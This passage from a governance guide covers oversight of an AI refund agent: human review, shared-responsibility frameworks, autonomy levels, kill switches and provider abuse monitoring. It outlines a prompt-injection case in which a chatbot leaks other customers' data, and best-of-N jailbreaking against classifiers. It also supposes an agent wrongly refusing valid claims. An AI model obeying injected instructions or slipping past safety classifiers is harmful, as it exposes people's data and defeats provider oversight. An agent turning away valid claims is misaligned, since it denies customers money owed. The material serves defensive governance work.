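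This view assumes that the reviewer considers the case with enough time, information and authority to change the result. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. A reviewer who confirms a refusal in four seconds has not given the applicant the consideration she is owed. The view also assumes that someone can decide which decisions are serious, and that the people affected want to wait for a human. Most people waiting for a refund on a $40 shirt would rather have the money today.

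AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* argues for human review, rather than a fully autonomous agent, where a bad decision could cost a family its benefits. Its reasons are mainly about errors. American states face financial sanctions when more than 6 per cent of their decisions on food assistance are wrong. A sufficiently accurate agent would meet that concern, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the family is owed a human decision.

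So the disagreement is partly about what the review is for. A limit at the gateway prevents overpayments more cheaply and reliably than a person does. A customer whose claim the agent has refused needs a person to review the refusal, but only if she asks. The retailer could therefore let the agent pay claims within its limits and offer a human review to every customer whose claim it refuses.

It would then also have to change its gateway. The rule against refunds more than 30 days after delivery is a "forbid" rule, which overrides every permission. If the review software pays through the same gateway, a reviewer who agrees with the island customer can't send her the $40 until the governance office writes an exception for reviewer-approved refunds.

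## Who answers for the platform, the application and the review?

Several people had a part in the island customer's loss of $40. A manager chose 30 days, the governance office turned that into a rule, the application team connected the agent to the gateway, and a reviewer agreed with her complaint but couldn't pay. Companies often confuse being responsible, which means doing the work, with being accountable, which means answering for the result. A reviewer can be responsible for checking claims while the head of online customer service is accountable for whether customers get the money the retailer owes them.

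When businesses first moved their systems to the cloud, many weren't sure whether they or the provider would be liable for a breach. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), both turned out to be liable, and the shared responsibility model grew out of that confusion. AI adds more parties: the company that trained the model, the team that gave it instructions and tools, and the people who check its work.

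### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform, an application and its usage. For the refund agent, the platform is Bedrock and the model it hosts. The application is the software the retailer built, including the agent's instructions and its connections to the order records and the payment service. Usage is how people work with the system. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* counts what staff type in, the company's acceptable use policies and "the oversight you put in place" as usage, so the reviewers belong to that layer.

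Each layer needs its own protection. The platform has a content filter, and the application has a second safety system that inspects the material the software assembles for the model and the model's exchanges with plug-ins, data sources and other AI applications. Protecting the usage layer depends on access controls, policies and training, and Microsoft wants that training to cover attacks that use convincing fake text, voices and videos. Reviewers who judge torn coats need this training too, because a customer can now generate a photo of a torn seam.

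How the work divides depends on what the retailer rents.

| Layer | Own model on rented servers (IaaS) | Managed model platform (PaaS) | Finished AI product (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The provider supplies the machines; the retailer runs the model and its filters | Mostly the provider | The provider |
| Application | The retailer | The retailer | The provider builds it; the retailer chooses settings |
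| Usage | The retailer | The retailer | Mostly the retailer |

Microsoft's general principle gives whoever performs a task the security duties that go with it. But a provider can run a control that the customer configures. On Bedrock, AWS runs the violence filter and the retailer's governance office chooses its strength. AWS would be at fault if the filter didn't run, but the retailer would be at fault if the office had set the strength too low for the messages the retailer receives. Microsoft counts configuration among the duties that always stay with the customer.

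Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, to move to a managed platform if those don't meet their needs, and to build a model only if they have deep expertise. This order keeps the customer's share of the work small and favours what Microsoft sells.

For the retailer, the main weakness of this scheme is that it has only two parties. The manager who chose 30 days and the reviewer who couldn't pay both count as "the customer", and "the provider" may cover both a cloud company and a separate firm that trained the model.

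### Five layers and eight roles

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, has a more detailed scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May. The framework extends earlier schemes such as Microsoft's from three layers to five. CoSAI says it complements NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 by setting out who does each part.

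| Layer | What it covers | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Governance, legal compliance, decisions on how to use AI | The decision to let software pay refunds |
| AI information | Who owns the data, what agents may read, use of unapproved AI tools | Order records; complaints that staff paste into private chatbots |
| AI application | Products and agents built on models | The refund agent |
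| AI platform | Services that host and run models | Bedrock |
| AI model provider | Training data, model development, known weaknesses | The firm that trained the model |

CoSAI also defines eight roles. The model provider trains the model, the model-serving role runs it and returns its answers, and the AI platform provider supplies the underlying computing and interfaces. The agentic platform provider supplies the software in which agents plan and call tools. A data provider supplies data for training or for the application. The application developer builds the product, and AI system users work with it. AI system governance sets the rules and checks whether people follow them.

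One company can fill several roles. For the refund agent, AWS is the platform provider, and it also serves the model and supplies the agent platform through AgentCore. The retailer fills at least the application developer, governance and user roles. CoSAI noted that AWS had published no AI shared responsibility model of its own by May 2026, so the retailer would have to work out for itself who fills which role.

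CoSAI's main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity", though other parties can be responsible for doing the work or can support it. Chuvala (2026) restates the rule in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, writing that "shared" is not a valid final answer. Chuvala is a security consultant who helps companies apply the framework.

The rule is useful because each supplier has a plausible excuse after a failure. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team cites the model's limits. Cisco, IBM, Meta, Anthropic and other technology companies contributed to the framework, so suppliers helped write the rules that divide blame between them and their customers, although the coalition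 does give suppliers some uncomfortable duties.

### Filters, safety systems and overrides

CoSAI's appendix assigns individual components. Two of them matter directly to the refund agent.

| Component | Model provider | Platform provider | Agentic provider | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Supports | Supports | Supports | Responsible |
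| Application safety systems | Supports | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |

CoSAI would make the model's developer accountable for content filtering, which suits a company that buys a chatbot directly from that developer but doesn't suit the retailer. AWS built the retailer's filter, the governance office chose its settings, and the model's developer may have had nothing to do with either. In its example of a data leak, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for guardrails at the application level. The retailer would do better to treat operating the filter and choosing its settings as separate activities, with AWS accountable for the first and the governance office for the second.

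The developer answers for the results of application safety systems, such as the checks on a refund tool, but the organisation that uses the system does much of the work. This causes little trouble at the retailer, where both belong to the same company. If a supplier had built the agent, the supplier would answer for safety systems that the retailer's staff operate every day, and the two companies would need to agree on what proper operation means.

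CoSAI treats it as a critical requirement that people can immediately override any autonomous agent. It makes application developers responsible for building the override mechanisms, and organisations accountable for the override policy and for training staff in it. At the retailer, the application team builds the screen on which a reviewer can refuse a refund, and management decides which refunds each reviewer may refuse.

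However, CoSAI's description of agent platforms lists override mechanisms and monitoring dashboards among the platform provider's duties. Both assignments can be correct, since a platform may offer a way to pause an agent and the developer then connects that control to a review screen. A company has to check how much its platform supplies. The retailer, for instance, has to build its own approval step.

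### How accountability moves with autonomy

CoSAI grades agents on a scale of autonomy adapted from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for levels of automated driving.

| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | CoSAI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Everything | Provide information | Search |
| L1, human-initiated | Starts each action | Single steps | Code completion |
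| L2, human-approved | Reviews and approves plans | Act after approval | Drafting documents |
| L3, human-supervised | Monitors actively | Act within guardrails | Automated testing |
| L4, human on the loop | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Scheduled reports |
| L5, full autonomy | Looks back afterwards | Decide across domains | Research agents |

CoSAI also numbers its layers L1 to L5, so "L4" in its document can mean either the platform layer or an agent with a person on the loop.

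At L0 and L1, the user or the organisation is accountable for what the agent does, because a person starts every action. At L2 and L3, the application developer becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour and has to build the approval steps or enforce the guardrails. At L4 and L5, the agentic platform provider shares that accountability with the developer. The organisation remains accountable for the agent's boundaries, the escalation rules and people's ability to intervene. At L5, CoSAI also wants contracts that cover the results of decisions across domains.

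Higher levels require more evidence. Agents at L2 and L3 need a documented test of the override every quarter. For L4 and L5, CoSAI requires a test of the kill switch, which shuts the agent down, every month or after each deployment. Companies with agents at L3 or above should review the classification quarterly.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy*, most organisations that deploy agents have no formal classification. This is one author's rough estimate, based on conversations and industry surveys.

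Many agents are hard to classify because they don't fit a single level. The refund agent issues a $40 refund on its own, which is L4, but needs approval to refund a $900 sofa, which is L2. Under CoSAI's scheme, accountability for its behaviour would differ from one request to the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its five levels by the user's role when working with an agent, which at least allows the role to change with the task.

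Grading each action is more precise. AWS uses three tiers, and *Agentic Accountability*, a 2026 paper, uses four, based on how much is at stake and whether anyone can undo the action. Its top tier contains actions that an agent may never take, even with approval. *Agentic Accountability* applied its tiers to 177 recorded AI incidents, and 23 per cent of those it could classify fell into the top tier. It also warns of "tier laundering", in which several low-risk actions, such as ten $400 refunds on one order, add up to a high-risk one.

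It is also odd for accountability to move away from the organisation as autonomy rises, since the organisation usually chooses the level of autonomy. Suppose the retailer buys an agent and switches off its approval step to save money. CoSAI's scheme would give the supplier of the agent platform a share of the accountability, although the supplier had no part in that decision. The organisation's duty to set boundaries could cover this case, but only if the retailer records who switched approval off.

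### Five tiers of intervention

CoSAI gives an example of how people might intervene when an agent goes wrong.

| Tier | Type | Trigger | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | No fixed time | Automated |
| T2 | Active redirect | Agent approaches a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3 | Pause and review | Breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
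| T4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | Emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Head of security or another executive |

As an incident gets more serious, the response has to be faster and the person in charge more senior, but only the mildest tier is automatic. An incident commander who is asleep or in a meeting won't halt an agent within ten seconds of a violation, and an executive is unlikely to respond faster.

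tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends automatic triggers that stop an agent when it takes too many actions, makes too many errors or spends too much. A person then verifies that the stop worked. The post also advises writing down how long each switch takes. In its example, turning off a feature takes 45 seconds to reach every server. If the agent is still running after 60 seconds, the engineer on duty should change the code, which takes about eight minutes.

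Those delays could be expensive for the retailer. If a fault made the agent send ten $40 refunds a second, it would pay out $18,000 in 45 seconds and $192,000 in eight minutes. The agent normally handles about seven requests a minute, so a trigger that stops it at 60 payments a minute would end the faulty payments within about six seconds, although it might also stop the agent during a busy hour after Christmas. Someone senior still has to decide when to switch the agent back on, but that decision can take longer.

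None of the tiers covers an ordinary approval, such as a $900 sofa refund, because it breaches no policy. The reviewer who decides on the refund doesn't appear in the table either. CoSAI offers the table as an example, and a company can add a tier for routine cases.

### A prompt injection that exposes personal data

CoSAI works through one incident in detail. An attacker sends a customer-service chatbot a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. The guardrails don't catch it, so the model reads a connected database and gives the attacker other people's personal information.

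CoSAI divides accountability for this among four parties. The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider answers for infrastructure protections that limit how far the damage spreads, such as keeping each customer's processes separate. The application developer answers for input checks, guardrails and limits on data access. The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could read, and having a plan for incidents.

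These failures don't matter equally. If the database returns only the signed-in customer's own orders, a successful injection could make the agent produce nonsense or propose a wrong refund, but it couldn't reveal another customer's address. CoSAI says the developer's controls should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The application team would therefore be the first people to question at the retailer.

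The model provider's share of responsibility is harder to define. Microsoft tells customers to deal with prompt injection through input checks, access controls and monitoring. CoSAI also holds model providers accountable for how susceptible their models are to it. But no model reliably separates instructions from data, so in practice the provider's duty is largely to test and improve its models and publish what it knows. The retailer can plan around the weaknesses the provider discloses, but it shouldn't expect a model that nobody can trick.

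CoSAI also divides accountability by type of text. On a managed platform, the cloud customer (here the retailer, not the shopper) is accountable for user input and the system prompt, the agentic provider for the prompts that control planning and tool calls, and the model provider for built-in safety prompts. CoSAI lists accountability for documents that the software retrieves for the model as "shared". The retailer would therefore be accountable for an instruction hidden in a shopper's message, but no single party would be accountable for the same instruction in a retrieved document, despite CoSAI's rule.

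CoSAI wants companies to ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns the fix?" instead of whose fault an incident is. In this case all four parties might have something to fix, and somebody has to lead them. CoSAI makes the deploying organisation accountable for incident procedures. To help readers work out who detects, contains and removes the problem, it supplies a prompt they can give to an AI model along with the document. That may produce a useful first draft, but people have to agree on who does what before an incident.

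The people whose data leaked will complain to the retailer anyway. The Knowledge at Wharton article *Who's Accountable When AI Fails* argues that an institution can't outsource its responsibility or delegate it to a language model. Similarly, a Canadian ruling held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. The retailer can seek compensation from a supplier later if its contract allows.

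### Who answers for the refund agent

None of CoSAI's eight roles is a reviewer. "AI system users" comes closest, but CoSAI expects users to follow policies, report anomalies, and rely on others for security controls. A reviewer at the retailer, by contrast, can refuse a payment. "AI system governance" has authority, but it sets rules for whole systems rather than deciding individual cases. CoSAI's model governance committee has seats for an executive sponsor, compliance, operations and security, application development, infrastructure, and vendor management, but no separate seat for reviewers.

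The retailer can add them. The table below follows CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity, but separates duties that CoSAI combines.

| Activity | Does the work | Answers for the result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model and documenting its weaknesses | Model developer | Model developer | Model documentation, results of adversarial tests |
| Running the model and the content filter | Platform provider | Platform provider | Outside auditor's report, filter findings |
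| Choosing the filter's settings | Governance office | Head of governance | Tests on the retailer's own messages |
| Limiting the agent to one customer's orders | Application team | Head of the application team | Failed attempts to read another customer's order |
| Setting the refund policy | Customer-service and finance managers | Head of online customer service | Approved policy, refusal rates by postcode |
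| Turning the policy into gateway rules | Governance office | Head of governance | Rule checks, replay of past cases |
| Showing reviewers accurate evidence | Application team | Head of the application team | Review screens compared with order records |
| Deciding a referred refund | Reviewer on shift | Reviewer on shift | Logged decision and reasons |
| Giving reviewers time, training and authority | Reviewers' team leader | Head of online customer service | Cases per shift, training records |
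| Stopping all refunds | Automatic trigger, then engineer on duty | Head of the application team | Monthly test of the stop |
| Leading the response to an incident | Incident lead | Head of security | Records of drills |

Under this table, the head of online customer service answers for the island customer's $40, because the 30-day policy worked as written and was unfair to her. If the policy had said that the 30 days end when the customer posts the parcel, but the rule had counted until the parcel arrived, the head of governance would answer for the $40 instead.

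The rows about reviewers need more care, because one bad approval can have several causes. Suppose a reviewer approves a $900 refund for a sofa that was never returned. If a software update had removed the warehouse record from her screen, the application team is responsible. If the record was on the screen and she had time to read it but didn't, she is responsible. If her shift left her too little time to open it, the head of online customer service is responsible. The log entry would show her name and the word "approved" in all three situations, so the retailer also has to record what the screen showed and how many cases she had that day.

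### Two parties accountable for one agent

CoSAI breaks its own rule in several places. It makes accountability shared at L4 and L5, and its table of evidence names two accountable parties for each of the information, application and platform layers. Its summary of cloud models marks every layer as managed by the provider even where the customer rents bare infrastructure, yet gives the customer full accountability for those layers, with no default controls from the provider. The retailer should use the more detailed tables in the appendix, which avoid that contradiction.

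Chuvala defends the rule by dividing the activities more finely. If a company runs its application on the servers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and sends requests directly to Claude, Anthropic's model, then Cloudflare answers for keeping the application running and Anthropic answers for keeping the model available. These are separate platform activities, so each has one accountable party. If the company used Claude through Bedrock instead, AWS would answer for the platform, and the company would have to go to AWS for evidence and incident reports.

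The same method works for much of the shared accountability at L4. The platform provider can answer for whether the gateway enforces the rules as written, and the application team for whether those rules require a warehouse scan. The model's errors of judgement are harder to assign. If the agent offers $60 to a shopper who should get $80, no supplier has clearly failed to do its job. Chuvala holds the cloud customer responsible for accuracy because it accepted the risk and designed the application around it. That is fair here, since the retailer decided to let a model work out the amount. It also means that dividing responsibility more finely tends to leave the cloud customer with whatever no supplier has agreed to cover.

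Adding rows to a responsibility table also creates more boundaries where people can misunderstand each other. *CISO Perspectives Shared Responsibility at Machine Speed*, a post on the cloud provider Oracle's own blog, argues that companies should judge shared responsibility by operational outcomes, "not just ownership matrices". CoSAI schedules tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, for the third month of its implementation phase. The retailer could use the sofa or the data leak as the incident, call the suppliers' emergency contacts, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

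### What a table can't enforce

CoSAI says its framework doesn't define consequences for failing to meet a duty. It leaves these to regulation, contracts and governance policy, and advises organisations to make sure their contracts cover remedies at each boundary between layers. The retailer can enforce the rows that name its own staff through job descriptions and management. The rows that name AWS or the model developer only describe what the retailer expects, unless those companies have agreed to them.

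Suppliers may have agreed to much less responsibility than CoSAI's framework assigns them. ISACA, an association for people who audit and govern information systems, notes that model providers' terms often disclaim any warranty for the accuracy of outputs. A developer can therefore be accountable for the model under the framework and still owe the retailer nothing when the model gives a wrong answer. A retailer that buys on standard terms may have little power to change them, but it can check them before deciding how much the agent may pay without human approval.

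Chuvala recommends a contract clause that requires the model developer to give notice of any change that could affect the customer's tests. He also warns that Anthropic's contracts don't specify how autonomously a customer's agent may act, so the customer has to write that down itself. CoSAI suggests asking the model provider for test results, the cloud provider for an independent audit of its controls, and the agent platform's supplier for a description of the override mechanism. These documents are easier to get than a promise to pay damages. The law can also assign duties regardless of what is in a company's table, as the EU's AI Act does for deployers of high-risk systems.

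### The reviewer who takes the blame

Naming a reviewer as accountable can make things worse. Critics object that a reviewer without enough time or authority takes the blame for decisions other people made. In a refund system, for example, a developer chose what the screen shows, a manager set the number of cases, and a model produced the recommendation, but the log has the reviewer's name beside the approval. When a refund goes wrong, the company can say a person checked the payment, and discipline or retrain that person without changing anything else.

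ISACA compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership, and the customer to a driver, who must obey traffic laws and answers for accidents. It says people who use AI must likewise take responsibility for the output, verify it and check it for harmful content. ISACA calls this the typical human-in-the-loop control.

The comparison works for someone who writes a report with a chatbot, because that person can take time to read the text and decide not to send it. A reviewer at the retailer is more like a driver who has to keep to a timetable and sees the road through a small window that somebody else positioned. Suppose she gets 300 cases in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If a proper check takes four minutes, the cases need 20 hours of work, and she can't do her duty however careful she is.

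Defenders of human review reply that an organisation can prevent this by defining the reviewer's duties and giving her the authority and resources to carry them out. *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online guide that recommends requiring approval for actions such as refunds above a threshold, requires that the reviewer have "the time, information, and authority to actually say no". IT Revolution describes how Waymo, which operates driverless cars, gives its remote staff a clear role and the means to perform it. When a car meets confusing signs at a construction site, it can request help from a specialist, who sees live data from its sensors and has the authority to guide it through.

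However, Waymo's cars request help with a specific problem. A reviewer who has to notice, unprompted, that one refund in a hundred is wrong has a harder job, and time and authority may not be enough. The reply also depends on the organisation being honest about its own part. Managers who draw up responsibility tables can easily give the reviewer a duty and forget the row about her workload.

Approval software can shift responsibility too. Some systems let a reviewer approve all future actions of the same kind with one click. AWS advises against unlimited approvals of this kind because they effectively remove human oversight from a whole class of operations. It recommends restricting each standing approval to a specific command or resource, excluding high-risk actions or asking again at set intervals, and making every approval revocable. If a tired reviewer at the retailer clicked "always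 allow" for sofa refunds, she would move them from L2 to L4 by herself. The retailer should leave that decision to the person who sets the refund policy and remove the button from the reviewer's screen.

The retailer can also let reviewers return a case undecided when evidence is missing or they run out of time. Returned cases shouldn't count against the reviewer, and the retailer should report any rise in their number to the head of online customer service, who answers for staffing. Before the table takes effect, the reviewers should read their rows and say whether they can do what those rows require.

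## What do model developers and cloud providers monitor themselves?

The retailer sets its own filters, writes the gateway rules and appoints the reviewers. AWS and the firm that trained the model run further checks that the retailer didn't ask for and can only partly switch off. Providers call this abuse monitoring. Software scans for signs that somebody is using a model for a cyberattack, fraud or something else the provider forbids, and the provider's staff may read what the software flags.

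Suppose the refund agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic sells it directly and through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it belongs to a group of models that are much more capable than earlier ones and riskier if misused. Anthropic sets conditions on data storage and on access to these models, and the conditions apply on every platform that sells them.

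### The same model from Anthropic and from Bedrock

AWS sells Fable in two ways, through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS (Libnanews, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the stored data itself, as it does for customers who buy from it directly. So two companies can both get Fable through AWS and have different people reading their flagged messages.

| | Anthropic's platform, direct or through AWS | Amazon Bedrock |
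|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Anthropic's | Anthropic's and AWS's |
| Who scans stored text for misuse | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who may read it | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | AWS staff |
| How long it stays | 30 days, or longer for an investigation or a legal duty | Up to 30 days |
| Who can suspend access | Anthropic, which enforces its own policy | AWS, for one model or all of Bedrock |

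The Bedrock column follows AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which in October 2026 named Fable 5 and 5.1. Libnanews reports that AWS also keeps Fable 5.2 traffic for up to 30 days by default, so the rules on human review are probably the same for that model.

On Anthropic's platform, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an approved reviewer can get access when, for example, the automated systems flag something, and that each access is recorded in a log the reviewer can't alter. On Bedrock, AWS stores the conversations and doesn't share them with Anthropic.

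Anthropic's usage policy still applies on Bedrock, even though Anthropic can't see the traffic there. AWS's software looks for breaches of both AWS's terms and the model developer's, so AWS helps enforce Anthropic's rules. The retailer therefore has to read both companies' policies. AWS tells public-sector customers to check the developer's policy before they build, because developers restrict uses such as surveillance, biometric identification and "automated decision-making and profiling". Some of these restrictions are absolute, and the developer can lift others on request. An agent that refuses refunds makes automated decisions, so the retailer should check how the policy treats such decisions before the application team starts work.

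If AWS suspects that a customer has broken the terms, it may email the address on the AWS account to ask how the customer uses the model. It may suspend access if the customer has broken the terms or doesn't answer. If the address belongs to someone who has left the retailer, the email could go unanswered and the refund agent could stop working. About 20,000 requests would pile up over a weekend. The retailer should use an address that several people check, and decide in advance whether another model or the reviewers would handle refunds during a suspension.

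### Allowing or refusing storage on Bedrock

Bedrock customers can choose among four storage settings. According to AWS's *Data retention*, "none" forbids storage, "default" allows whatever storage the model normally requires but not human review, and "aws_review" also lets AWS staff read the text. The fourth and most permissive setting once allowed AWS to share text with the model's developer, but AWS no longer does so.

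Each model has a minimum level. Fable 5 and 5.1 need "aws_review", so calls from an account set to "none" or "default" fail. Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, works at "none", and AWS stores nothing from it even if the account allows review. The retailer can avoid this storage by choosing a less capable model, which may be good enough for handling returned coats.

The governance office can make this choice for the whole company with a service control policy that stops any account from allowing review. AWS publishes two samples. One forbids all storage and has a version for each of the two interfaces through which staff can change the setting. The other permits storage but forbids human review, and it covers only one of the interfaces. A company that copies the second sample should add the other interface, or a team might still be able to switch review on.

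The setting applies to one region at a time. If the customer lets AWS send requests to other regions, AWS stores the text in the region that processed the request. A retailer that must keep customer data in Ireland therefore has to check whether AWS can send its requests elsewhere, as well as where its own databases are.

At 10,000 requests a day, AWS would hold about 300,000 of the retailer's requests at any time, including personal details. The two AWS pages differ on which of these requests AWS might review. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to text that a classifier has flagged, while *Data retention* says AWS may review "any request". The retailer should ask AWS which page is right before telling customers who can see their messages.

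### Azure OpenAI, Bedrock and Google Cloud

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models, has its own version of this review. As Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* described it in 2024, authorised employees could read prompts and answers only after the monitoring system had flagged them. They had to look up each request individually, from a secured computer, with a manager's approval. For services in the European Economic Area, these employees were based there.

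The table's Google Cloud entries cover only Anthropic's models and rely on Anthropic's account of them. A dash means Anthropic leaves that point to Google's terms.

| | Azure OpenAI | Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Google Cloud, Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider keeps | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, normally 30 days |
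| Review by provider's staff | Yes, of flagged text | No; automated detection only | Yes, of flagged text | – |
| Where the text stays | Microsoft's cloud | AWS | AWS | Google's cloud |
| Opt-out | By application, for eligible customers | On request, for eligible customers | For customers Anthropic accepts | For customers Anthropic accepts |
| Possible suspension | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

All three clouds exempt some customers from having their prompts and answers stored, but none lets customers opt out simply by changing a setting. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who meet its criteria. If it approves one, it stores no prompts or answers from that subscription, according to a 2025 reply on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft warns that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review, and tells customers to be ready to respond to notices of suspected abuse to avoid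 a service interruption. According to another reply, on Microsoft Q&A, customers who opt out accept full responsibility for finding misuse internally.

The retailer could build that kind of monitoring, but it would need staff to run it. The trade-off is much better for a bank with a security department.

Even with an opt-out, if Bedrock's software detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may store and review the image and report it to the authorities. The refund agent accepts photos from the public, so this could affect the retailer even if its staff have done nothing wrong.

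### Restricting who gets the model

Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5.2 under a second name, Mythos 5.2, with weaker safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, and most biology research. Organisations that need Mythos for this work have to apply to one of two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AWS applies the same condition on Bedrock.

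Developers restrict access to some models because attackers could use them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that an earlier Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

Restricted access takes effect before anybody sends a request, and customers can't override it. The retailer's governance office can forbid Mythos in every account, but it can't grant access that Anthropic has refused. The one exception is that companies on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without verification through a product called Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether they have been fixed. Claude Security limits what users can do with the model, so Anthropic relies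 less on knowing who they are.

If the retailer's security team asked Fable to attack the payment service as a test, the classifiers would probably block the request. On Anthropic's own services, an older model answers instead. On Bedrock, the customer's software has to make that switch. If the application team hasn't planned for a refusal, its agent could get stuck in the middle of a case.

Anthropic counted about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 in early testing on its own products. It says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the lower count can't confirm this without the detection rate from the same test.

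Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, a person who gets past Fable's classifiers may reach much of what Anthropic reserves for verified organisations. Anthropic therefore also wants to look for misuse after it happens, which requires stored text.

### Privacy against the ability to see misuse

Some attacks are invisible in a single request. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance, 300 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

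1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A filter can't connect the 300 messages if it judges each one separately and then discards it. Nor can it connect the messages of an espionage campaign spread over many sessions, or those of a thief using a company's stolen login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detection therefore requires storage "for a meaningful period of time". The argument is sound, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks its stored data has exposed, so it is hard to judge how much 30 days of storage adds.

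Storing prompts causes problems for honest customers. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold material that only certain people may see, and reviewers at a software company aren't among them. Bedrock customers didn't have to accept this before Fable 5. In early June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the checks as fully automated, with no human access to text. Fable 5 arrived days later, and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review.

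The security research firm Securosis objected that Bedrock had given up its neutrality and become a "passthrough" to the developer. AWS has since addressed most of that complaint by keeping the text and reviewing it itself. But if a Fable customer has no exemption, a person outside the customer's company can still read its flagged text.

*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) quotes a company report warning that Anthropic's data retention requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes OpenAI's August announcement of a system that monitors for safety without keeping customers' prompts.

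In late November 2026 Anthropic began rolling out a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer still has to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but can store them in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Software periodically scans this store for signs of serious misuse. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic is alerted too, but Metz reports that Anthropic can't open the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Bedrock customers who qualify get zero retention until 31 December 2026 while they wait for the system.

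This works well against a thief who has stolen the retailer's login, because the retailer is the victim and wants to know. It works less well if the customer itself, or the employee who receives the alerts, is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic would then know that something had happened but couldn't read the evidence. Anthropic would also find it harder to recognise a single attack that spans several companies. Limiting the scheme to eligible customers reduces these risks, since Anthropic can choose companies it has reason to trust.

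### Why this review misses a wrong refund

None of these systems checks whether the refund agent made the right decision. Anthropic's software looks for things like attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen logins. AWS looks for breaches of terms and holds customers responsible for what they put into Bedrock and what comes out.

Suppose a shopper threatens to burn down the warehouse unless she gets a $40 refund. A classifier may flag the threat, and an AWS employee may then read it to decide whether somebody broke a usage policy. That employee isn't deciding whether the shopper posted her shirt in time, which would take delivery records and an understanding of what the returns policy meant. Even an employee who spotted a mistake in the agent's arithmetic would have no authority to send her the money.

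Most wrong refusals wouldn't get that far. If the agent politely turned away 200 valid claims a day, the provider's 30-day store would hold 6,000 of these refusals, none containing a phrase that a misuse classifier should flag.

A retailer that keeps the data store in its own cloud account could sample refusals from it and compare them with the order records, if its privacy rules allow the extra use.

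## How well do people catch AI errors when they review them?

If the refund agent refuses a valid claim or proposes a refund that isn't owed, the retailer's own reviewers have to find the mistake, because nobody at AWS or Anthropic is looking for it. Gaube and colleagues call this error detection, which means noticing that an output is wrong and deciding whether to override it. Researchers have tested people on this and on a more demanding aim that Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone.

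### People and AI together, 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does at an approval gate.

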